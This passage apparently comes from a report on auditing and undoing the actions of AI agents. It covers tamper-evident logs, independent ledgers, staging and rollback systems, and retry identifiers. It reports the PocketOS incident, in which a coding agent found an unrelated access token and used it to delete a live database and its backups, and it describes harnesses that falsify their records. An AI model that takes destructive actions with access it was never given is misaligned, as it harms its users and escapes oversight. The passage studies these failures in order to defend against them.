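The firm followed its rule if the director approved these payments, but not if the manager did. The log would look the same in both cases, and another 30,000 entries in this format wouldn't show who approved them. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three outcomes when an investigator checks a rule against a log: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable.

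Their proof is short. Let F be the set of details that the rule requires, and R the set of details that the relevant entries contain between them. The rule is decidable only if everything in F is also in R. Here

F = {amount, approval, approver} and R = {time, amount, account, approval}.

The approver is in F but not in R, so the rule is undecidable. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a deep result, since it follows almost directly from the definition. But it means that whoever designs the log has to know the rules before the run, because nobody can later recover a detail that left no trace.

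The result is slightly too strong as stated. If an entry shows that nobody approved a $2,000 payment, the investigator can tell that the firm broke its rule without having an approver's name. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) allows for this. One proven exception refutes a claim such as "the director approves every large payment", while confirming the claim requires evidence about every large payment.

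A missing log entry doesn't prove that a rule was broken. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval" to recorded runs from several agent benchmarks. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. In one benchmark's banking tasks, where no approvals were recorded, the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs. These recordings weren't designed as audit logs, but a firm that counted every missing entry as a violation would also get false alarms. Zhao advises reporting the question as undecidable, naming the record that would have settled it, and treating the gap as a separate fault in record-keeping.

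New standards may not prevent such gaps. Zhao examined a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft requires records that reveal tampering, but its minimum list of fields includes only the requested action, not details such as an e-mail's recipient.

### Append-only, chained and signed records

A log that someone has altered can mislead an investigator even if it contains every necessary field. Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering from none, through append-only and hash-chained records, to signed records.

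An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. The storage software enforces this rule, so an administrator who can bypass it may be able to alter an entry without leaving a trace.

A hash chain makes alterations visible. A hash function turns a text into a short code, and in practice any change to the text gives a different code. Each entry in the chain includes the code of the entry before it. Here is an example with invented codes:

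| Entry | Content | Code of previous entry | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14, manager approves $2,000 to account ending 4417 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:15, agent pays $2,000 to account ending 9052 | 7c1e | b90a |
| 3 | 10:16, agent tells the supplier that it has paid | b90a | 42d7 |

The harness builds the chain in three steps:

1. It writes entry 1 and computes the code 7c1e from it.
2. It copies 7c1e into entry 2 and computes b90a from the whole of that entry.
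3. It copies b90a into entry 3 and computes 42d7.

Suppose somebody later edits entry 2 to show the account that the manager approved. The code of the edited entry is now e316, but entry 3 still contains b90a, and the mismatch reveals the change. A more careful forger would also recompute the codes of entries 2 and 3, which would make the chain consistent again. Deleting entry 3 would leave no mismatch either. An outsider who had kept a copy of the last code, 42d7, could detect both tricks.

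The harness can digitally sign each entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A forger without the private key can't sign an altered entry, but whoever controls the key can. A firm accused of falsifying its log therefore proves little by pointing to its own signature.

| Protection | What a successful check shows | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
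| Append-only storage | Nobody changed old entries through the normal software | An administrator bypassed the software |
| Hash chain | The entries are consistent with one another | Somebody rebuilt the chain or cut off its end |
| Hash chain, with the last code held by an outsider | The entries up to that code are the ones the outsider's copy covers | The entries were false from the start |
| Signature | The holder of the key signed these entries | The holder signed false entries |

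None of the protections in the table can rule out unrecorded events. If the agent sent a 31st letter and the harness wrote no entry for it, every code and signature in the log would still be correct.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a harness for coding agents, and then made aider falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs. Records can also have gaps when nobody intends to deceive. In 19 of 28 ordinary runs, SWE-agent, another coding harness, rejected some of the model's tool calls and left them out of its record.

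Careful reading is a poor substitute for such checks. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, one AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

### A second record

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose a record that the harness doesn't write. They kept a ledger of what passed between the harness and the model, and compared it with the harness's record. Entries found only in the ledger counted as omissions, and entries found only in the harness's record counted as inventions. In one set of runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Such ledgers are not yet normal practice. None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and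 colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

The manager already has a second record of payments in the bank statement. If the statement lists 31 payments and the log lists 30, the log is incomplete. If a payment is in the log but not on the statement, the money probably never left the account. The comparison works only for payments from that account, so she needs the company card's statement too. A mail server's records can serve the same purpose for letters if the agent has no other way to send them.

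Comparing an agent's log with a second record can reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which a mail server shows four e-mails from an agent's account, but the agent's correctly signed log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Giving the agent its own account would rule out the last possibility.

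### Gaps, costs and recovery

Nian and colleagues support their case for auditable agents with three sets of figures, all from tools they developed themselves.

The researchers used the first tool to scan the code of six open-source agent projects, and it reported 617 security findings. It rated 44% of these as critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The researchers argue that a system with basic security holes is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the findings don't measure the projects' logs. The count may also include many false alarms. When the researchers ran a later version of the tool on OpenClaw, it reported 680 findings, and an automatic review dismissed 615 of them as probably false, mostly because they reflected deliberate design choices.

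A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call, checks it against the rules, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each. At that rate, the 180 calls of the invoice run would take about a second and a half longer, while the model may need several seconds for a single step. This delay is therefore a weak reason for not keeping good records. But the figure doesn't include the cost of storing the records, the time somebody spends reading them, or any wait for a person's approval. Aegis was also more reliable at recording which component had made a call than who had originally delegated the task.

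The third set of figures comes from identifying which agent wrote what after logs have gone missing. The method hides a statistical pattern in each agent's text, which an investigator with the right keys can later use to identify the writer of each passage. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of the text correctly. In a harder test, where the researchers removed every agent's identity, accuracy in attributing whole agents was only 21.51% to 24.45%, compared with at most 4.17% for the other methods tested. The method could help show which agent drafted a misleading letter, but it can't recover a missing account number, check a rule or repair a falsified record, and somebody has to install it before the run.

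These results show that better records are feasible, but nobody has yet combined all the pieces to audit a real system. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this and say independent replication would strengthen their case.

### What the agent forgot

A complete log of tool calls can still leave out the cause of a failure. If Summer Yue was right that compaction removed her instruction, a log of tool calls would contain every deletion and no sign of why the agent had stopped waiting. In November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, proposed that the harness should also write a record whenever it moves information into, out of or between the agent's stores of memory. Three of these moves are particularly likely to lose something:

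- **Compaction** can drop the user's instructions. The harness should record which ones survived and which disappeared, and keep a link to the full history.
- **Consolidation** merges notes into long-term memory. An unverified e-mail about a supplier's new account number may become a plain statement that the number has changed. The harness should record where each note came from and how far to trust it.
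- **Rollback** returns the agent to an earlier state. The harness should record exactly what it restored, because the server that runs the model may still hold stored computations from the abandoned part of the run.

In one study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, such leftovers changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. In another study they cite, consolidation made some notes seem more authoritative than their sources in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

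They tested their records on 240 scripted runs. Half had no fault, and the other half each had one of six kinds of planted fault, such as a lost instruction or an approval that the agent reused after a rollback.

| Log | Faults detected | Original faulty step identified | False alarms in fault-free runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of the run's stages | 23.3% | 10.8% | 35.0% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
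| Memory records, simple checks | 91.7% | 91.7% | 0% |
| Memory records, with a model's help | 98.3% | 98.3% | 0% |

The simple checks compare codes, labels and names, so they missed instructions that the summary had lost through paraphrasing. The most valuable part of the records was the source of each piece of content. Without it, the researchers could trace only 48.3% of faults to the right step, down from 98.3%.

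These scores are almost certainly higher than real use would produce, because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault they had designed the records to reveal. The comparison with logs of tool calls is more informative, because even a careful reader of such a log could not find an instruction that vanished between two calls. The simple checks and records add little overhead. Each took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds and about 524 bytes of storage. Checking for paraphrased instructions takes more computation, because it requires an extra call to a model.

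*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and found that more of them dealt with storing and retrieving that information than with governing, recovering or deleting it.

### Identifiers and deployers' logs

The manager's own log is of little use to a supplier who wants to trace a strange letter. One measure Chan and colleagues proposed to help outsiders is for deployers, the companies that run agents for users, to keep activity logs. Deployers are well placed to keep them because an agent's inputs and outputs already pass through their systems. Providers of outside tools, such as banks, could keep logs too, though a bank's log would cover only the payments and not the e-mails that led to them.

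The second measure is an identifier, a label showing that an agent sent a message or request, and possibly which agent. Chan and colleagues leave open which actions carry the label, who can see it, and how specific it is. A label might show only that some AI agent was involved. A more specific one could link to an "agent card" listing the agent's deployer, user, permissions and past incidents. The supplier could then report the letter, and the deployer could find the run that produced it.

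Specific labels are much more useful than general ones in an investigation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish individual copies of an agent, since two copies of the same model may be working for different people. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that an agent should also disclose whom it is acting for. Otherwise a website can't distinguish a customer's agent from a malicious program using the customer's password.

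*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. Seven published stable labels and internet addresses that a website could check, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Ten gave users a detailed trace of the agent's actions, but the availability of a trace doesn't show how long the developer kept it or whether anyone could alter it.

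Signed requests are more promising than plain labels, which anyone can copy. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that an ordinary access token works for whoever steals it, while a signed request requires a private key that never leaves its owner. In the index, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes how the company, which carries traffic for many websites, checks such signatures. An IETF working group is drafting a standard for them, and specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity among the companies that publish the keys needed to check them. According to the security vendor CHEQ, Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs its bots' requests, and Google began signing some of its own in June.

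These signatures normally identify the company or platform that sent a request. They don't show which user gave the agent its task or whether the user authorised the action, so they provide only part of what Chan and colleagues proposed. Agents that people run on their own computers may also have no identifier. But most of these agents still call a model on a company's server, and that company could keep a useful second record. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues found that the model provider's stored copy of every call matched their ledger exactly.

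### The privacy objection

An audit log of the invoice run would contain suppliers' bank details, their prices and the text of thirty letters. If the agent had opened the payroll folder, the log might also contain everyone's salary. A thief, or an employee who shouldn't be reading the log, could do more harm with it than the agent did.

Chan and colleagues worry more broadly that as agents take over more of what people do, a record of an agent's activity becomes a record of its user's life. Because many agents run through a few companies, their activity may also be easier to monitor than people's own, and governments or the companies could abuse that ability. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR limit what firms may collect. Some model providers promise business customers not to store their prompts, which protects privacy but removes a possible second record of the agent's activity.

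Nian and colleagues reply that this is a reason to design logs better rather than abandon them. A firm can limit its logs to the fields its rules require, remove personal details and encrypt the rest. Chan and colleagues suggest matching the detail of a log to the risk of the task and restricting access. A regulator studying general trends might see only totals, while an investigator would have to show a compelling need before seeing a named person's records.

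Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing some identifiers with keyed hashes. An ordinary hash gives an eight-digit account number little protection, because a computer can quickly try all 100 million possibilities. A keyed hash mixes in a secret key, so only someone with the key can test guesses. The manager could still see that the approved account and the paid account had different hashes, without either number appearing in the log. The firm can keep the full text of letters in a separate, restricted store and put only a hash of each letter in the log. It could then delete an old letter without breaking the chain.

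These replies work well when a rule concerns amounts, accounts or approvals, but less well when it concerns what a letter disclosed, because somebody has to read the letter to find out. Nian and colleagues concede that they haven't established which privacy measures leave a record good enough for an audit.

The objection therefore matters more for some tasks than for others. The manager's firm keeps its invoices and business letters anyway, so a log of payments adds little new sensitive information. But the user of an agent with access to somebody's private mailbox might reasonably accept a less detailed log that she can delete after a few weeks, even if some questions can then no longer be answered.

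### After the damage

An audit log can't reverse an agent's actions. If an agent sends $2,000 meant for a supplier to a stranger's account, and the supplier complains three weeks later, even a perfect record of the transfer won't recover the money.

But the log can show the manager how far the damage extends. She can search it for every payment to an account that differs from the one in the ledger. If she finds three, she can call those suppliers first instead of asking all thirty whether their money arrived. This works only if the log contains the account numbers and matches the bank statement.

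She can then start to correct the mistakes. The log gives her the time, amount and destination of each payment, which the bank will need to ask for the money back. It also gives her the exact text of each letter, so she can send corrections only to the suppliers the agent misinformed. The sooner she starts, the better her chances of recovering the money, since the recipient may be spending it. Nian and colleagues include the delay between a violation and its detection among their measures. A program that compared the log, the ledger and the bank statement every evening would cut that delay from three weeks to less than a day.

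The log also helps establish who was responsible. It might show that a fraudulent invoice contained the new account number, that the agent used it instead of the number in the ledger, and that the harness displayed it on the approval screen. It can show that somebody using the manager's account clicked "approve" at 10:14, but not whether that person noticed the number was new.

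## Undoing and withholding actions

An audit log can tell the manager which payments went to the wrong account, but she needs other tools to put them right:

- **Restoring a saved state:** the harness brings back a copy from before the action, such as this morning's version of the ledger.
- **Compensation:** the harness takes a second action that makes up for the first, such as asking for a refund.
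- **Staging:** the harness prepares the action but withholds its effect until a person or program has checked it.

Restoring a saved copy works only for records the firm controls. Restoring the ledger, for example, does not bring money back from a supplier's bank. Compensation can also address effects outside the firm, but someone there may have to cooperate. Staging holds actions until they are checked, which leaves little to undo if the check fails but also delays correct actions.

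### Transactions and sagas

Database engineers worked out these ideas decades ago. A transaction is a group of changes that a database carries out completely or not at all. To move $100 between two accounts, for example, the database subtracts the money from one and adds it to the other. If the program crashes between these two steps, the database reverses the subtraction. The changes become final only when the transaction commits.

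Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) separates changes that a database can undo from "real" actions, which nobody can undo. A cash machine, for instance, can't take back the notes it has paid out. Systems usually hold a real action back until the rest of the transaction has succeeded.

Transactions work badly for long jobs, because the database may have to lock the records they use and keep everyone else waiting. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job into short transactions T₁, T₂, ..., Tₙ, each of which commits at once. Each also has a compensation, C₁, C₂ and so on. If the job fails after step j, the system runs

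T₁, T₂, ..., Tⱼ, Cⱼ, ..., C₂, C₁.

Other people can see and act on the half-finished work in the meantime.

### The invoice run as a saga

Suppose the agent handles the invoices one at a time. After the third payment, the harness stops it because it has been working through last month's folder. The firm had already paid these invoices, so the harness has to undo everything. Finding, reading and matching an invoice changes nothing, which leaves eight steps to compensate:

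| Step | Action | Compensation | Order of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter invoice A in the ledger | Cancel the entry | 8th |
| 2 | Pay supplier A | Ask A for a refund | 7th |
| **3** | **Write to A (full recovery is impossible after this)** | **Send A a correction** | **6th** |
| 4 | Enter invoice B in the ledger | Cancel the entry | 5th |
| 5 | Pay supplier B | Ask B for a refund | 4th |
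| 6 | Write to B | Send B a correction | 3rd |
| 7 | Enter invoice C in the ledger | Cancel the entry | 2nd |
| 8 | Pay supplier C | Ask C for a refund | 1st |

The harness undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If it cancelled the ledger entry for C first, the refund would have no entry to match.

Before step 3, a refund from A could leave both firms about where they started. But A can't unread the letter, and may already have acted on it, perhaps by sending the next order.

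Compensations can also fail. The saga's guarantee assumes that each one eventually succeeds, but supplier B may refuse to return the money or be bankrupt. The refund requests are also letters, so a mistake in one creates a new problem.

Undoing everything isn't always right, either. If the run had stopped because the firm's account was empty, the first three payments could have been correct, and reversing them would only do harm. A trip is different, since a hotel booking may be useless without the flight. Somebody therefore has to decide which actions should be undone together. For most faults in the invoice run, each invoice should be its own saga.

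### Irreversible steps last

In this example, the agent passed the point of no return at the sixth of its 180 tool calls. A different order would avoid that:

1. The agent reads and matches all thirty invoices.
2. It enters them in the ledger, where the firm can still cancel the entries.
3. It prepares thirty payments and thirty letters, which the harness withholds.
4. A program compares the account numbers with the firm's records, and the manager checks the whole list.
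5. The harness releases the payments.
6. It releases each letter once the bank has confirmed the payment.

The agent can now make all 180 calls before anything leaves the firm. If the manager sees in step 4 that the invoices are from last month, the harness discards the payments and letters and cancels the ledger entries. She is also more likely to notice the old dates when she sees thirty of them in one list than when she sees only one.

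The manager approves the batch with one decision, but each payment can still succeed or fail separately. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that software sitting above several independent services can't make their effects happen all at once. If the 18th payment fails, the first 17 have already gone out. The letters therefore go out only after the bank confirms the payments, so that no supplier hears about a payment that didn't happen.

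### Two systems that withhold effects

Atomix, Mohammadi and colleagues' system, sits between an agent and its tools and handles each action according to how reversible it is. A refundable hotel booking goes through at once, and Atomix cancels it if the task fails. Changes to local files can wait until the task commits, and e-mails and bank transfers always do. For a delayed action, the agent receives a reply that the action is queued and continues working.

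The researchers tested Atomix on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, using an agent built on GPT-4.1. They made each tool call fail at random with a probability of up to 30%, far higher than in normal use. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the task and left behind no duplicates or other unwanted effects. At the highest failure rate, Atomix succeeded in 17 of 30 tasks (57%), while six other recovery methods, including an ordinary saga, succeeded in 0% to 7%.

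However, a seventh method, which restored a saved state and replayed the work from there, also succeeded in 16 of 30 tasks, so Atomix's extra machinery made no measurable difference to recovery in this test. The machinery should matter more for irreversible actions, because restoring a saved state can't unsend an e-mail. In a separate test, Atomix held back all 500 e-mails that should not go out and released all 500 valid ones. But if a developer mislabels an irreversible tool as reversible, Atomix will let its actions through immediately.

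Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a prototype from June 2026 that stages an agent's whole task. The agent changes a private copy of the files, called shadow state, while the real files stay as they were. Messages and other external effects go into an outbox. The rule for releasing them is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

Cordon may commit task T only if the task satisfies the constraints C, the external effects E are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo the agent's writes W and deletions D. The constraints cover what the user currently wants, what the agent may do and the firm's policies.

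Staging also shows what a command does, which may not be clear from its name. In one test, a routine-looking helper command tried to change the remote login settings. In another, a clean-up command deleted many files, all inside a folder the agent was allowed to use. Cordon stopped both because it checked the resulting changes.

The main test had 45 workflows, each leading to a harmful effect. Without protection, the agent carried out all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, noticed five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45 in time. But Chen and colleagues wrote those versions themselves and designed the workflows around risks that build up over several steps. The perfect score shows that Cordon works as designed, but it is weak evidence of how Cordon would handle risks nobody planned for.

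Cordon didn't reduce the agent's success rate on two sets of ordinary tasks, but it did add time. When a policy approved every request in the 45 workflows, the average task took 31.4 seconds, up from 25.6. The delay would probably be much longer with a human approver, since the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took about 33 seconds on a single request.

Chen and colleagues also compared Cordon with Git, the version-control system that many programmers rely on to undo an agent's work. They ran five scripted failures three times each, undid the damage, and checked whether the task could continue:

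| Method | Differences left behind (median) | Task could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands left the agent's new files in place because Git wasn't tracking them. Adding a clean-up step removed those files but didn't restore changed file permissions. The five failures are too few to show how often this happens, but a programmer who assumes Git can undo everything may be wrong.

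### Compensating from a log

Robust Agent Compensation (RAC), from May 2026, lets actions take effect and undoes them if something fails. In Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, the harness logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC does the following:

1. If the fault looks temporary, it tries the call again.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a model to find another tool for the job.
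3. If that fails too, it goes through the log in reverse order and compensates every completed action.
4. It tells the agent what it has undone.

A developer can list the compensating action for each tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", or include it in the tool's description. Otherwise, RAC uses a model to find one.

Perera and colleagues tested RAC on existing sets of tasks and added three with faults that the instructions didn't mention. In the hardest, which they call the "Grand Rollback", an agent has to book flights for three people and the third booking always fails. The agent should then cancel the first two. They ran each task three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that newer ones have since surpassed:

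| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Third booking fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

SagaLLM is an earlier system in which a model plans the whole saga in advance. Perera and colleagues had to repair its published code, so it may not have performed as its designers intended. With the stronger GPT-5.4, ordinary agents without RAC handled the permanent breakdowns in all three runs. But every method, including RAC, failed all three runs of the "Grand Rollback". Three runs per task are too few to rank the methods, but the results suggest that a better model still needs a reliable undo.

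A more worrying weakness is that RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it finds no compensation for it. Perera and colleagues explain that raising an error instead would interrupt harmless actions that also have no compensation, such as printing text to the screen. But the least reversible tools are also the least likely to have a compensation. If RAC found none for the letters in the invoice run, it could skip them and still finish its rollback without an error. Waghmare and Sufi's rule of treating unknown tools as irreversible is safer but causes more interruptions.

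Systems like these are still rare. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey of persistent agents offered any rollback, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery from corrupted stored information succeeded or what resources it took. The 27 include systems that restore only the agent's own memory, so even fewer can undo an external effect. The survey isn't a complete census, but the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback, so their search probably doesn't explain the low count.

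### Agents that succeed until something fails

An agent that completes its tasks in normal conditions may still handle faults badly. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by running each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. In the main test, the server carried out the agent's request, but the confirmation was lost and the agent received an error instead.

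Two small open models ran 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer, in 2,880 pairs of runs, each with one normal run and one run with a fault. The models completed the task in 2,406 of the normal runs (83.54%). In 1,124 of those 2,406 pairs (46.72%), they also reached the right result without duplicates in the run with a fault. When the harness simply retried after an error, 53.33% of trials ended with a duplicate, such as a second charge to the customer.

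Newer models did no better. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79.20% of the normal runs, but with simple retrying they recovered in only 21.48% of the cases they could otherwise complete. The harness contributed to this result because it repeated failed calls up to three times without checking what had happened. The figures don't measure how often agents fail in practice, since the researchers put a fault into every second run.

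How well an agent recovers depends heavily on when the fault occurs. On four workflows, the two newer models recovered at these rates:

| Harness's response to an error | Fault before the change | Fault midway | Fault after the change, before the confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Retry with a request identifier | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Check what happened, then retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

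An agent can safely retry an action that has changed nothing. If the change is complete, checking before retrying can prevent a duplicate. A half-finished change is the hardest case, because the agent has to repair it and may not have a tool for that. In one workflow, a leftover lock file stopped Git from working, and checking first didn't help the agent get past it.

### When the bank's answer never arrives

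Suppose the agent tells a bank to pay a supplier $2,000, and the connection drops before the bank replies. The bank may have made the payment, rejected it, or not finished processing it. The supplier may be paid twice if the agent tries again, or not at all if it gives up.

The agent can check the bank statement, but a payment missing from it hasn't necessarily failed. The statement may lag behind the bank's own records, or the bank may carry out the first request after the agent has looked (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*). A missing payment is good evidence of failure only once any time limit has passed that the bank guarantees for processing and displaying it.

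The standard remedy is a unique request identifier, also called an idempotency key:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a code for this one payment and saves it.
2. It sends the code with the payment.
3. The bank carries out the payment and remembers the code.
4. If the harness hears nothing, it sends the same payment with the same code.
5. The bank recognises the code and returns the original result without paying again.

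Attaching an identifier to each request works very well when the server supports it. On UndoBench's wire transfer task, simply retrying led to double payment in 35% of trials, and identifiers eliminated the duplicates. But only three of the 12 workflows used servers that checked the identifiers. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12, the newer models' recovery rate rose from 33.20% to 97.24%, with no duplicates. The manager's harness can attach an identifier to every request, but it can't make a bank or a mail service check it.

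The choice of code also matters. UndoBench's harness calculated it from the task and the details of the call. If a supplier sent two genuine invoices for the same amount, a code based only on payee and amount would make the bank ignore the second payment. If the agent reworded a letter before retrying, a code based on the letter's text would change, and the supplier could receive both versions. A code based on the invoice number and the type of action would avoid both problems.

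Identifiers have other limits. Servers may delete them after a while, so an agent that retries a week later could still pay twice. Identifiers also don't work across payment methods, because the card company has no record of the ones sent to the bank. And an identifier can stop the bank from repeating a payment to the wrong account, but it can't correct the original payment.

If no identifier is available, the harness has to choose whether to check, wait, retry or ask a person. Zhu and colleagues used a simulation to test how well models make this choice. Out of 58 cases, the models completed the task and could prove it in nine when they saw only the available evidence, and in 30 when a planning program also recommended each step. Software blocked unsafe actions in both conditions. In a separate set of 37 cases without a model, the planning program and three simpler programs each completed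 28. Fixed rules may therefore be enough for many cases, although the simulation gave every program a full list of ways the service might behave, which no real bank provides.

Some cases have no safe automatic answer. Zhu and colleagues keep "unknown" as a possible outcome, separate from success and failure. In the invoice run, the harness should set that payment aside, ask the manager to phone the bank, and continue with the others.

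### A restored agent that pays again

Restoring an agent to a saved state can cause it to repeat an action. Suppose the harness saves the agent's state at 10:00, the agent pays a supplier at 10:05, and the program crashes at 10:10. Restoring the 10:00 state removes the agent's memory of the payment but doesn't reverse the payment, so the agent pays the supplier again.

To prevent this, the harness needs to keep its record of external actions intact when it rolls back the agent. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, the software that runs agents, that saves a record of each intended action before sending it. Under its rule that "reopen is not redispatch", if the runtime crashes before the outcome arrives, it marks the outcome as unknown when it restarts. It may then ask the service for a receipt, if the service offers one, but it may not assume that the action failed or blindly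 send it again.

If the manager withdrew the agent's access to the company card at 10:07, restoring the 10:00 state must not restore that access. In Zhang's design, withdrawing a permission overrides the saved state.

### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides software to car rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, had given the agent a routine task in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when a login credential didn't match. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent the command, which took nine seconds to delete the volume.

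Several safeguards failed together. The explicit safety rules Crane had written for the agent didn't stop it, and the token gave access to everything in the account, including the ability to delete it. Railway's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately, as Railway confirmed within days (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Whether a deletion could be undone therefore depended on whether someone requested it through the website or the API.

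The backups also appeared to be lost. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that they were on the same volume as the database, so one call removed both. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable. Either way, PocketOS had no copy it could reach. Rental companies lost access to reservations and new customer records, and Crane was still working to restore service 30 hours later.

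Railway eventually recovered all the data. It keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any, and the agent's token evidently couldn't delete them. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported. It now delays the deletion of backups as well.

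PocketOS was lucky that its host, Railway, kept such copies. Another customer, who had deleted data from inside a database, asked for the same kind of recovery in a Railway forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A reply said the case was very different because Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of a whole volume.

The means of recovery must lie outside the agent's own permissions. A backup that the agent can delete protects against a failed disk but not against the agent. Those permissions include any the agent can obtain, not only the ones somebody meant to give it, since this agent used a token it had found. The manager should therefore keep copies of the ledger under a separate login that is stored nowhere the agent can read. The agent also shouldn't be able to empty the mailbox's trash, shorten a deletion delay or edit the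 harness's record of what it has sent.

Staging has the same weakness, because Atomix and Cordon can withhold only the actions that pass through them. The PocketOS agent sent its command straight to Railway's API, so software that watched only a list of approved tools might have missed it. Cordon would have been more likely to catch it, because it runs commands in a sandbox that blocks network access by default. But if the agent's work required a connection to Railway, somebody would have had to allow it.

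### The price of being able to undo

Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". But delay can cost money. If a supplier offers a 2% discount on a $2,000 invoice for payment the same day, holding the payment overnight for a check would cost the firm $40, far more than the $12 that checking a payment of this size saved in the earlier example. The harness should still stage the payment, but it has to send it to the manager for review that day.

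Staged work can also go out of date. A colleague may change the real ledger while the agent's entries wait for approval. Cordon therefore checks that the staged changes still match their targets before committing them, and Atomix abandons a task if something it relied on has changed. These checks protect the colleague's work, but the agent may have to start again, and long delays make conflicts more likely.

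Saved copies take up storage and time. Cordon copies the working folder before it runs a command, so large projects take longer to start. To limit this, it leaves out some folders that change often, including the one where Git keeps its history. Copies also preserve information that somebody may want to erase. If the agent stored the payroll by mistake, a 48-hour deletion delay would keep it available for that long after someone deleted it, and a backup might keep it much longer. A firm needs a separate way to delete such data permanently that the agent cannot use.

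False confidence may be the most serious drawback, because a manager who believes she can undo an action has less reason to check it first. None of the tests of these systems included human users, so they don't measure how strong this effect is. But people can easily be wrong about what they can undo. A programmer may not know that Git leaves untracked files in place, and Crane found that he couldn't access his backups when he needed them.

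The manager can find such gaps by rehearsing a recovery before the agent's first real run. She can set up a copy of the ledger with made-up entries, delete it using the agent's login, and try to restore it without that login. She should also time the recovery, since a week would be too long if suppliers expect payment on Friday.

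## Who answers for actions the user could not see or stop

If the agent sends $2,000 to a stranger's account and nobody can recover it, somebody has to bear the loss, and people will ask whose fault it was. It is easy to blame the manager, because she set the task and was supposed to be supervising. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, which told users "you're always in control", as an example of how companies cast the user as the responsible party.

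### The argument from knowledge and control

The case against blaming the user automatically has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame a supervisor for an action only if she was able to know about it in time and able to change it.
2. Users of agents that run long action chains often lack at least one of these abilities.
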